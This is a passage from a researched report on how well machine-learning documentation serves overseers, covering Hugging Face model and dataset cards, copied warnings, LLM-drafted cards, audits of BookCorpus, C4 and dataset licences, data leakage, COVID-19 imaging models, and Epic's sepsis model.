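Limitations sections were rare, but those for the 1,000 most downloaded models were fairly long, at about 150 words. One card included a warning that the model might ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (words and word fragments), which a user can check in a few minutes. Another said that the training data "may contain all sorts of biases", which gives an overseer nothing specific to test. Among the top 100 models, 89% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, for example that a model is not a clinical diagnostic tool. Like the toxicity classifier's warning against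 automatic moderation, such a disclaimer can help an overseer detect misuse only if the overseer knows how somebody is using the model.

Limitations sections also became less common, by about 0.3 percentage points a week after adjusting for model type. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. But the number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline could also come from more casual uploaders who wrote very little.

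These rates don't measure usefulness. Developers often list hyperparameters, but a buyer will rarely find a fault by reading them. Environmental impact is the rarest section in the table, and completing it on every card would not reveal that a smile detector fails on older men. Test results by group are also rare, but they did reveal that failure in Mitchell and colleagues' sample card. An item can be common because it is easy to write, or rare because it is expensive, embarrassing or irrelevant. Still, readers cannot use a missing entry to detect a defect.

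Software can also easily change a section's fill rate. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 had text that matched the template of Hugging Face's automatic training tools, which wrote part of the card as well as building the model. The emissions figures may be accurate, but the count is weak evidence of whether developers care about emissions.

### Adding cards to 42 popular models

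Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The researchers then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, using 92 similar models without new cards as controls. They estimated the effect as

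effect = (change for models given a card) − (change for control models)

so that anything affecting all the models, such as a general rise in traffic, cancels out.

Downloads of the 26 models that received cards in the week of 7 November 2022 rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the controls, so the estimated effect is almost zero. Downloads of the 16 models that received cards a week later rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change among the controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving (24 November) fell within the three weeks after both batches, and the controls were measured over the same holiday. With so few models, a handful could account for the difference between batches.

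Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that better model cards help people detect problems. A good card may attract users because it explains how to run the model. If it revealed a serious fault, some users should choose another model, and the better card would then reduce downloads, the outcome the experiment measured.

### Dataset cards

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied Hugging Face dataset cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. In March 2023, Hugging Face had 24,065 datasets, of which 14,011 had a card file. Of those files, 6,578 were empty, leaving 7,433 cards to study. The suggested template has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had something in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

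Popularity may encourage people to write better cards, better cards may attract users, or well-funded teams may produce both popular datasets and full documentation. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The text is distributed very unevenly across sections, which the 86.0% figure doesn't show. In the top 100 cards, description took up 36.2% of the words and structure (the fields, the examples and how the data are split) took up 33.6%. The considerations section, which covers social impact, biases and other limitations, took up 2.1%, or 21 words in a 1,000-word card. A card can therefore count as complete with only a sentence or two on the subjects that matter most to someone looking for a defect.

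Some creators did give specifics there. One card for an audio dataset reported that women were fewer than half of the speakers in most languages. An overseer with the recordings could check that and then test whether a model trained on them does worse on women's voices.

Yang, Liang and Zou also asked five people to rate 150 of the cards. Guidance on using the data scored lowest, at 1.14 out of 5, and preprocessing scored 1.21. The best predictor of a card's overall rating was how comprehensive it seemed, and longer cards seemed more comprehensive. These raters weren't looking for faults in the data, and a developer could get a good rating from them by writing more.

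### Copied warnings

In July 2024, Rao and colleagues searched 461,181 model cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethics, misuse or similar subjects, and found them in 64,116 cards (14%). About 96% of those cards had a risk section identical to one in another card. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 different texts, each used in 24 cards on average. If each text is counted only once, about 0.6% of the cards searched had a risk section.

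Developers often make a new model by further training an existing one, and the new model can inherit the old one's faults, so repeating the original warning is better than deleting it. But the copied text can't describe what the further training changed, which is what an overseer of the new model most needs to know. Someone who has read the warning once also learns almost nothing from the other 23 copies.

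Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller set of popular models. They grouped near-identical passages and read one from each group so that repeated text would not dominate their results. Even in this more varied sample, developers usually described ethical risks only briefly and suggested few remedies readers could act on.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The figure of 42.8% for models with cards is out of date. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Anyone can download and modify the weights of these models. Of the 500, 498 had a card. A licence was stated for 85.0%, though a stated licence can be wrong, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model.

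Chae and colleagues also report "safety-specific fields" in 75.2% of the models, a much higher share than in the older counts of limitations sections. This figure is better read as an upper limit on how many of these cards discuss safety at all, because it appears to rest on a keyword search with some very broad terms. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count. The list for information security includes "availability". These two categories were the most common, with 256 and 288 models respectively, while bias came third with 183.

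Among the 500 models, downloads did not predict how many of these keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more, and cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords than cards from Alibaba's Qwen team. This is consistent with the earlier link between popularity and fuller cards, because all 500 models are popular.

Chae and colleagues argue that three items are missing from current practice. They do not count how often each one is absent, so this is an argument about what cards should contain:

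- Lineage, meaning the models that a new model was built from, including any whose outputs served as its training data. If researchers find a fault in one model, lineage tells overseers which others to check.
- The origin of safety training, meaning whether people, another AI model or fixed rules taught the model what to refuse. A model taught by another may share its blind spots.
- Observed behaviour, meaning what the model did when somebody tried to misuse it, for example through role-play or a gradual escalation over several messages.

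The last item would replace statements such as "may generate harmful content" with a result a tester can try to reproduce. The proposed template also has spaces for evaluation conditions, such as the size of the test set, the date and whether a person or a model judged the answers.

In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues rated the information in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. About 40% named no out-of-scope uses. These rates of coverage are far higher than those Liang and colleagues found, but they don't establish a trend, because Mamirov and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 100 cards.

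They also had language models search public sources and score the documentation of 50 models, for less than $3 in total. The documentation lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148), invented facts, known as hallucinations (124), and child safety tests (116). This ranking depends partly on the scoring rules. Each of those items is worth up to four points per model, so the 50 models could lose up to 200 points on each, compared with 50 on energy use, which is worth one point per model. The 50 also included vision models, and a model that only labels images may not need a test for deception.

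The most informative recent count covers only 48 cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) started with 1,000 highly popular models on Hugging Face, kept only long cards in English, with at most one per organisation, and sorted the contents into Mitchell and colleagues' template. Even among these unusually full cards, 44 of the 48 had no results for combinations of groups, such as older men, and 14 had no results for single factors either. Forty-five gave no decision threshold, the score at which a system switches from one answer to another, though many models that generate text or images have no such threshold.

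Another gap is later monitoring. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ten model cards, half of which earlier researchers had praised, with 43 requirements drawn largely from ethics guidelines. None of the cards explained how anyone would keep checking accuracy after release, though all ten explained something about the quality of their data and tests.

### Why sections stay empty

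Developers seem to find the section on risks harder to write than the rest of a model card. In a survey described in Hugging Face's *User Studies*, respondents ranked "Bias, Risks and Limitations" as the most challenging section to write and the second one they would read. The survey lists only eight respondents, including two engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. Their reading order was also close to the order in the questionnaire, so the second place may mean little. The finding about difficulty is easier to believe because that section is so often blank.

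Hugging Face responded by building a writing tool that suggests text for this section, based on wording from popular models of the same type. When the developer doesn't specify a type, the tool offers default text. The suggested text probably helped people who had never written a card before. It may also explain some of the identical risk sections that Rao and colleagues found later.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners, most of them engineers or data scientists. Some said that documentation did not count towards promotion, and one called it "a nice-to-have but always an afterthought". Companies also worried about revealing how their models worked. A policy manager reported that teams struggled to see why a model card's questions were relevant to them.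 All the interviewees already worked on documentation in some way, so developers who never write any may have worse attitudes towards it.

The Partnership on AI, where Chang and Custis worked, later ran trials at a software company, a start-up and a United Nations office. In *Documentation for Better Transparency*, Tanjaya reports that participants at all three often said that keeping documents up to date was a problem, and that they rated the time required as high and the money required as low. At the UN office, the teams submitting models could explain how their models worked but did not always understand the ethical implications, including limitations and bias.

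The reason an entry is blank affects what an overseer can do about it. A regulator may be able to demand the records if a developer knows about a weakness and keeps it secret, but there are no records if the developer never ran the test. In that case, a rule that requires an entry is likely to produce a vague warning unless it also requires the test.

### Cards drafted by language models

Language models can now write a card in minutes, which removes much of the work that practitioners complained about. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer tested how well a language model could do this for the same 48 models. They hid each existing card, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the model's other files and any associated papers, and asked it to fill in the template. They told it to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the files did not contain an answer.

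| Item | Blank in the human-written cards (of 48) | Blank in the generated cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| How the developers prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Which training datasets they used | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |

Across all 32 items, 530 of 1,536 entries were blank in the generated cards, compared with 512 of 1,536 in the human-written cards. So using a tool that was allowed to mark information as missing did not make the cards more complete overall. The tool did fill some gaps with details from papers and code that people had left out of their cards. That can help a buyer who reads only the card, but for an auditor who reads the papers, it does little more than save time.

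The tool had particular trouble with information that its sources lacked, such as which data the developers had used. A panel of language models compared the tool's statements with the cited files and found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three faulty sections in each of the others. Toma and colleagues did not check these judgements by hand. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong dataset size, and about 23% were guesses that went beyond it.

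In a separate test, an earlier version of Gemini only had to rearrange each existing card to fit the template, without adding anything. It added or distorted material in 147 of 1,440 sections, and the ethics section was one of the two worst affected. In ten cards, the tool pasted in the template's description of what an ethics section should contain, and a keyword count would record those ten sections as complete.

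Newer models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but they still couldn't report error rates by group if nobody had measured them. Those results remained blank in 41 of the 48 generated cards. An AI agent could add information useful to overseers by running the missing tests and publishing the logs. Smoother text alone would mostly improve the card's score, particularly when another language model does the scoring.

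## Checks of documents against the data and models they describe

Documentation is accurate if its entries match the data, model or system they describe. Measuring accuracy requires obtaining the thing described and comparing it with the entries, because a count of filled-in sections includes false entries as well as true ones. Researchers have made these comparisons for text collections, dataset licences, and models in political science and medicine. Their work also helps show which defects a reader could have found from the document alone and which required the data.

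### A late datasheet for BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of books from Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own e-books. Developers used it to train many language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT models. Its creators had described it in one short paragraph and six summary statistics. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, obtained the files and answered the questions in Gebru and colleagues' datasheet template, plus some of their own.

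| Question | Creators' description | What Bandy and Vincent found |
|---|---|---|
| How many books are there? | 11,038 | 7,185 different books, of which 2,930 appeared two to five times |
| Is anything missing from individual books? | All books have more than 20,000 words | 98 files were empty and 655 had fewer than 20,000 words |
| Are there errors, noise or redundancies? | No information | Many copyright notices, including 788 copies of a request that people who had not bought the book should buy it |
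| How do the genres compare with the whole site? (added question) | Totals for three of the 16 genres | Romance was 26.1% of the files, against 16.0% of the books listed on the site in 2021 |

The figure of 11,038 overstated the number of books because it was a count of files. The creators had sorted the files into genre folders, and a book listed under two genres had a file in both. Even a full list of the genre totals would have added up to 11,038, so careful reading could not have exposed the error. Bandy and Vincent found it by matching file names and comparing the contents, which anyone with the files could have done.

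They found all these defects by examining the data as they answered the questions. If the creators had answered "No" to the question about redundancies without checking, readers would have learned nothing from the entry. The question is useful mainly because it prompts somebody to check the data. Other people can then read the result without repeating the work.

The duplicates are beyond doubt, and many of the notices explicitly forbid redistribution, although Bandy and Vincent leave the legal position to copyright experts. The genre comparison is less reliable because it sets a collection from about 2014, with its duplicates, against a 2021 listing that left out adult erotica by default. The short files may be a fault in the surviving copy, because the individual book files contain about 170 million fewer words than two larger files that hold the same collection as separate sentences. Those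 larger files match the creators' published total of 984,846,357 words exactly, which helped Bandy and Vincent confirm that they had the right dataset.

They had to answer "Unknown" when asked who collected the books, over what period, and whether anyone had kept the raw data. Even years later, an outsider can work out much of what a dataset contains, but only its creators, who may forget, can describe how they made it.

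### The effects of a filter that everyone knew about

C4 is a much larger collection, with 365 million web pages that Google researchers selected from a public archive of the web. They wanted clean English text, so they discarded any page containing a word from a published list of obscene terms, and they disclosed this filter. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of the collection made with and without the filter.

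The filter removed about 8% of the pages and 21% of the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. Only 31% of a sample of removed pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The filter removed 42% of pages that software classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

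The software had learned these dialects from tweets and may have treated some of the listed words as signs of a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. But Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

In this case the original entry was accurate but did not reveal the defect. A reader could have guessed that a list of banned words would catch some harmless pages, but finding out how many, and whose, required examining the discarded text. A more useful entry would give the share of each kind of text that a filter removed.

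Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for test questions and answers from common benchmarks. A model that has seen a test's answers during training can repeat them without having the skill the test should measure. C4 contained 24.9% of the reference summaries from one test of summarising online posts and 15.5% from another of summarising news articles, word for word except for capitals and punctuation. On a test that asks whether a sentence answers a question, 53.6% of the sentences were in C4, though without the answers.

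These matches show that a model could have memorised test material, but not how much its score benefited. An entry on test overlap also goes out of date, because people keep publishing new benchmarks after the dataset is finished. A searchable copy of the data lets an overseer repeat the check for each new test.

Even a simple list of sources can reveal problems in a dataset. The website that contributed the most text to C4 was Google's patent search, which machine-translates foreign patents. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in languages other than English, so some of this "natural English" was probably machine-translated.

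### Wrong licences on dataset pages

A dataset's licence entry sets out what people may do with the data. A reader can compare this short entry with what the dataset's creators wrote. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, made this comparison for 1,858 text datasets that developers use to adapt language models to follow instructions. They traced each dataset to its paper and code repository, looked for a licence that the creators had applied to the data, and recorded whether it allowed commercial use. They then compared their findings with the licence entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their code and data.

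Between 69% and 72% of the licence entries were blank, depending on the site. Mahari and colleagues traced the datasets and found licences for all but 31%, so in many cases the licence existed but was not listed on the page.

They also report that the sites were too permissive in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases respectively. Those rates include blanks, for example where a page gave no licence and the creators had forbidden commercial use. Their detailed counts make it possible to look at the filled-in entries alone:

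| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a licence entry | 519 | 569 | 559 |
| Entry agreed with the audit | 349 (67%) | 260 (46%) | 478 (86%) |
| Entry allowed commercial use, but the audit found a restriction | 58 (11%) | 122 (21%) | 7 (1%) |
| Entry allowed commercial use, but the audit found no licence for the data | 112 (22%) | 164 (29%) | 31 (6%) |
| Other disagreement | 0 | 23 (4%) | 43 (8%) |

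More than half of Hugging Face's filled-in entries disagreed with the audit. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often copied a repository's code licence and assumed it covered the data too.

Some of these disagreements are debatable. The audit treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a ban on commercial use. Those terms made up 12.3% of the licences it recorded, and Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that the terms may not bind people who got the output from somebody else. The audit also relied on what creators wrote about their own datasets, and creators do not always own the text they collected.

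A wrong entry can do more harm than a blank one. The audit found restrictions on 432 datasets. Hugging Face listed no licence for 217 of them and wrongly showed 122 as open to commercial use. A cautious company that trains only on data marked for commercial use would avoid the 217 and use the 122. It would have avoided the 122 too if their entries had been blank, though Hugging Face's records would have looked less complete. Such mistakes are hard to undo because removing a dataset's influence from a finished model usually requires expensive retraining.

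The difference matters less to a company that treats every blank licence entry as permission. Either way, a link to the creators' licence text would let an ordinary buyer check the entry in a few minutes.

Researchers sometimes miss correct information that is already available. They often use German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, to test whether algorithms treat men and women equally. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) points out that documentation already showed that nobody can reliably recover the applicants' sex from the data. The paper cites eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used the applicants' sex despite this.

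### The order of steps in a scientific model

Researchers usually test a model on data they kept out of its training. Data leakage happens when the model uses information it would not have in real use, for instance because some test data influenced its training, and it makes the test score too high. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews that found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

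One sentence about method can reveal leakage between the training and test sets. Suppose a researcher wants to predict civil wars from 1,000 yearly country records, only 20 of which include the start of a war. Models often learn rare events badly, so the researcher copies each war record until there are ten of each. The researcher then randomly assigns each record to the training set, with a probability of 80%, or to the test set.

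Consider one war record that lands in the test set. It has nine identical twins, and the model has seen it before unless all nine landed in the test set too. The chance of that is

0.2⁹ ≈ 0.0000005

or about one in two million. A model that merely memorised the war records would look almost perfect. If the researcher had split the data first and copied only the training records, about four of the original war records would be in the test set, and the model would have seen none of them.

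"We balanced the classes and held out 20% of the data for testing" is true whether war records were copied before or after the test data was held out. If the documentation instead says "We held out 20% of the data, then copied war records in the training set only", an overseer who knows about leakage can tell that the copying did no harm, provided that the sentence is accurate.

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked papers on civil war. Their search found 124, and 12 predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage. These four were also the only ones to claim that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one of them, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so information could pass between the two. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected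 the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the four papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 points on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The 2022 preprint of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* says that nobody could have caught any of these four errors by reading the papers. But most of the reviews it covers examined only the text of papers, not the code, and the reviewers still found many cases of leakage. One model for predicting high blood pressure used, as an input, whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor could spot that from a list of inputs. Other researchers had put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets, which a description of how they divided the patients would reveal.

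Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a form called a model info sheet to bring out these details. Its 21 questions ask the researcher to justify three claims:

- The test data stayed separate from the training data at every step, including the preparation of the data.
- Every input is legitimate for the task, and none is a stand-in for the answer.
- The test data come from the population that the scientific claim is about.

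They tried the form on the four faulty papers and concluded that it would have revealed every error. But they already knew where the errors were, so this is a weaker test than giving the form to the original researchers or to reviewers who did not know about the errors. They also warn that a wrong answer on the form could falsely reassure a reviewer, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

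Asking researchers about the order of their steps can reveal leakage that they wouldn't report if asked about it directly. Someone who doesn't know that copying records before splitting the data is a mistake will answer "no" to a question about leakage, but can still say truthfully which step came first.

Readers can also use the size of the test data to judge a result. Nine of the 12 civil war papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One reported a score of 0.85 from test data that included only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95. A reader who knows the test included only 11 outbreaks has good reason to distrust the comparison, even without the data.

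### Children in the COVID-19 data

In 2020, researchers built hundreds of models to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed 61 of them in detail and judged none fit for clinical use (*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, 2020).

Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a public dataset of pneumonia patients. These patients were children aged one to five, which the papers commonly failed to mention, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score well by telling children from adults. Because age varied along with the disease, the test could not separate the two, a problem called confounding. Roberts and colleagues recognised the problem because they knew where the images came from. Many papers made the source harder to recognise by using the name under which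 somebody had reposted the dataset. Reporting the patients' age range in each group would have revealed the fault even to a reader who had never heard of the dataset. However, 26 of the 37 papers on deep learning (models with many layers of artificial neurons) did not report demographics for the groups of data they used.

Tracing sources also revealed duplicates. People had combined public collections and released them under new names, and Roberts and colleagues called the results "Frankenstein" datasets. The makers of one had merged several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. A researcher who used such a dataset could train and test on the same images while believing they came from separate places. One team reported an external validation, which is a test on data from another place or time, but the collection it used included both of the datasets it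 had trained its model on.

The list of sources gave reviewers a reason to suspect these models, but it could not show what a model had learned. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes experiments on models built like the published ones. Most of these models' performance came from shortcuts, partly because images with and without COVID-19 came from separate datasets. The same shortcuts can exist at other hospitals, so a model that passes an external validation may still be relying on them. A good external score therefore does not make up for a missing description of where each group of images came from.

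Roberts and colleagues started with 319 relevant papers and excluded most of them for failing minimum standards, chiefly of documentation. Among the 215 deep learning papers they excluded, 61% did not adequately explain how the researchers chose the final model, and 58% did not adequately explain how they prepared the images. Some of the excluded papers had appeared in leading journals. The review does not show whether the models in the excluded papers were better or worse than those in the 61 papers they kept, because the reviewers had too little information to examine the excluded models closely.

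### Signed results and declared parents

Cryptographic attestation could let outsiders check some entries without seeing the data or the model. The developer computes a hash for each of the model, the test data and the testing program. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A protected part of a chip then runs the test and signs a record that links the score to the three hashes. An overseer who trusts the chip's maker can verify the signature. If the model on sale has a different hash, the score is for another version. Outside reviewers have also found this problem in reports by frontier developers.

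Attestation would miss most of the defects described above. It guarantees that a stated computation produced the figure, but the computation may be the wrong one. A signed count of BookCorpus would still give 11,038 files, and a signed test on the copied war records would still look almost perfect. Attestation would help more if developers used it for the checks that outsiders want. For example, the chip could search a private training set for a benchmark's questions and sign the number of matches. Dodge and colleagues did a similar search openly for C4.

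Some claims are easier to check. If a card names the model the developer started from, and the weights of both models are public, an overseer can compare them, because weights usually remain similar after further training. Anyone with access to a model can also rerun a benchmark, but a score lower than the reported one proves little unless they know the conditions of the original evaluation.

### Systems that outsiders cannot open

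Researchers could make these comparisons only where they had the data, the code or a detailed description of the method. BookCorpus was no longer public in 2021, and Bandy and Vincent got it through a security hole on its creators' website, then reported the hole. Google had released the programs for making C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues note that the makers of similar collections never released them. The licence audit covered datasets already in wide public use.

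This makes it risky to apply the error rates to closed systems. A large company may have lawyers who check every licence and engineers who remove test questions from the training data, or it may have made the same mistakes and be under no pressure to find them. Kapoor and Narayanan were able to find four faulty papers because the code was available, but nobody could examine the work of researchers who had kept their code private. The people doing these checks also chose their subjects partly because they were popular or poorly documented, so the rates may not be typical even of open datasets.

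Published work can be hard to check too. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) tried to work out which personal characteristics, such as sex or race, each of 280 experiments on fair algorithms had used. For 47 experiments (17%), they did not have enough information to make even an educated guess.

Outsiders can sometimes test a closed system by its results. Researchers did this with a sepsis model and measured lower accuracy than its vendor had reported. Such a test can show that a reported number is wrong without showing why. A regulator with the power to demand the training data and processing records could look for the cause with the methods Bandy and Vincent used, without needing a security hole.

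## Medical AI: documents compared with later performance

Medicine is one of the few fields where outsiders can compare what a developer wrote about a model with how the model later performed. US regulators require some of the documents, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps public records of device recalls. Hospitals record what happens to each patient, so researchers can check old predictions against outcomes without examining the model's internals. Medical documents are not necessarily better than those in other fields, as the review of COVID-19 imaging models showed.

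### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic record software in many US hospitals, offers those hospitals a model that warns of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* describes the first version as a form of logistic regression that uses demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data. The model gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

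Epic reported the model's accuracy as an area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose someone picks one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, both at random. Then

AUC = P(the patient with sepsis has the higher score) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Epic gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, with no single estimate.

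Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found that the sepsis model's AUC was 0.63 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, covers 38,455 hospital stays over about ten months. They also calculated how an alert threshold of 6 would have affected staff.

| Result at a threshold of 6 | Hospital stays |
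|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with sepsis that the model flagged in time | 843 (33% of those with sepsis) |
| Stays with sepsis that it missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| All stays that it flagged | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Flagged stays that really had sepsis | 843 (12% of those flagged) |

The model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, was 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was 12%. Doctors had already started treating many of the 843 patients with sepsis that the model flagged. Only 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis cases, had not received antibiotics promptly.

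One hospital system's results may not be typical, but the meta-analysis combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Even the top of that interval is below the range Epic reported. Results also differed between hospitals far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of performance at any one of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches the accuracy Epic reported.

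A large hospital could have found the gap quickly. If m patients with sepsis and n without it produce an AUC of A, a standard approximation for the error in A is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (m × n)

With A = 0.63, 100 patients with sepsis and 1,400 without, the standard error is about 0.03. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.69, which excludes every value Epic reported. Michigan Medicine had about 120 stays a day in the study, so it would have needed less than two weeks of data for a sample this size. Deciding which patients had sepsis takes longer, because no single test is definitive. Wong and colleagues had to combine official surveillance criteria, diagnosis codes and signs of organ failure.

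The researchers used the model's scores and the patients' records to discover that it missed two-thirds of the cases. A hospital could have done the same without seeing Epic's figure. The figure did give the researchers a claim to contradict, and a hospital that hadn't seen it would have had less reason to complain to Epic.

### The entries that could have warned a hospital

The most useful warning would have been for Epic to state which scores it counted and how it decided when sepsis began. A score that jumps after a doctor has ordered antibiotics comes too late to help, but it still counts as a correct prediction in a careless test. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after the onset of sepsis, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, well within the interval Epic reported.

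Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with later Michigan data in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was 0.62 for scores recorded before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also removed scores from the period after clinicians had recognised the problem. Much of the apparent skill seems to have come from what the doctors had already recognised.

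None of this establishes exactly how Epic ran its own tests. Its figure may have been accurate but measured something less useful, in which case a check for false statements would have found nothing wrong. Ross (2022), in *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms*, reported that Epic later adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

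The list of inputs also included medication, so a reader could have asked whether the model was using the treatment to predict the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a blood pressure model that did this with blood pressure drugs. Medication can also be a legitimate input, because a patient's other drugs help indicate risk. A precise list would name the drugs and give the time from which each order was available to the model.

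Another medical case is a stronger argument for documenting the outcome an algorithm predicts. In a letter to the federal government, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a study of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The entry "outcome predicted: health care costs" would have let a hospital committee see the danger without any data, provided that someone on the committee thought about who gets expensive care, but a vaguer entry such as "predicts health risk" would have hidden it.

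Two Epic models suggest that a hospital should worry more about an unclearly defined outcome than about a short list of development sites, though two models are too few to settle the matter. Epic's interval for its sepsis model came from three sites. Its model of unplanned readmissions was tested at only one, but had a smaller gap between reported and later performance. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 for that model, and the meta-analysis gave a combined AUC of 0.70 from five outside studies with 145,595 patients. Readmission is also much easier to define than sepsis, since a patient either comes back or doesn't. The 0.70 is uncertain, however, because three of the five studies had a high risk of bias and one used Swiss hospitals.

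The AUC summarises how well a model ranks patients across all possible alert thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. The studies in the meta-analysis used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms, and a hospital can't work out from the AUC alone how many of either to expect.

Even sensitivity at a stated threshold is not enough. The share of alerts that are right also depends on how common sepsis is:

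positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) / [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

where specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves alone, and rate is the share of all patients who have it. At Michigan Medicine, the sensitivity was 33%, the specificity 83% and the rate 6.6%, which gives 12%. In a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 4%, or one real case in every 26 alerts. A document that states all three numbers lets a hospital substitute its own rate before it buys anything.

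There is a further complication, which is that the model scores each patient again and again. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* points out that many validations are done per patient, for example by taking the highest score during the stay, when they could also judge each prediction separately. The choice can change the result enormously. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each hour of falsely flagging a patient, independently of the hour before. Over a ten-day stay of 240 hours, the chance of at least one false alarm is

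1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

A vendor could truthfully report a false alarm rate of 0.1% per prediction even if one in five long-stay patients set off a false alarm. The one-in-five figure assumes that a patient's scores are independent from hour to hour. Real scores are not, so the true share would be lower, but a reader still needs to know whether the document reports the rate per prediction or per patient.

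### Twelve model briefs and a second version

Epic gives its customers documents called model briefs. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the briefs for 12 Epic models with 15 published guidelines on how to report a medical model, which together list 220 different items. The median completion rate was 39%.

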